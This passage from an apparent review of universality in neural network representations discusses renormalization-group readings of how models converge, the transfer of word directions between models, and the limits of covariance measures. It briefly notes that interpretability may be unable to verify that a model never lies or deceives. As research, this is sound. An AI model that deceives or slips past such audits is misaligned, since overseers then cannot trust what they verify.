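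The corresponding observation would be disagreement between networks that falls as a power of their size, with the same exponent for different pairs of architectures. If the disagreement is 0.2 at one billion parameters and 0.1 at ten billion, it should be 0.05 at a hundred billion. The plateau that Murphy and Brostow found does not fit this pattern. Differences between the models' training data could explain the plateau, but then those differences are not irrelevant in the RG sense.

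To distinguish the two readings more directly, researchers could train pairs of models of increasing size on two corpora that differ in a controlled way, for example in how often certain words occur together. If the kernels reflect the data's statistics, the models should remain different however large they become. If a fixed point controls the kernels and the difference between the corpora is RG-irrelevant, the difference between the models should shrink at a predictable rate as they grow. Predicting that rate would require defining how representations are coarse-grained and rescaled, which none of these studies does.

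### Carrying findings from one model to another

Interpretability researchers often study one model and hope to learn about others. Under strong universality, a circuit found in a small model would also be present in a large one. Under weak universality, studying the small model reveals the range of possible solutions, but researchers still have to check which ones a new model uses. Chughtai and colleagues think a periodic table of features may still be possible, but their networks were tiny and their task had an exact mathematical solution.

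Murphy and Brostow tested transfer between much larger models. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's word directions to another's, then applied it to the directions for 300 other words. Adding a transferred direction changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, related and unrelated, in much the same pattern as adding the receiving model's own direction, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. Directions from language models also changed a vision–language model's description of a photograph, for example from a dog to an elephant, in 87 per cent of tests, compared with 99 per cent for that model's own directions. In image classifiers not trained on text, the transferred directions had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifiers' own directions.

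Findings about common words may therefore carry over well between language models if a translation is fitted to each pair of models. These experiments used single words and did not test more complex properties, such as a tendency to deceive.

Models can also agree on a feature that researchers have misinterpreted. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, two networks may agree perfectly on those photographs whether they have learned to recognize cows or pasture. Researchers would need photographs of cows elsewhere, such as on a beach, to tell the difference.

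Claims that a feature is absent are the hardest to transfer between models, and they are difficult to support even for a single model. Paulo and Belrose found that a second dictionary trained on the same activations contains interpretable features that the first lacks. This undermines some researchers' hope of listing all of a model's features to verify, for instance, that it will never lie.
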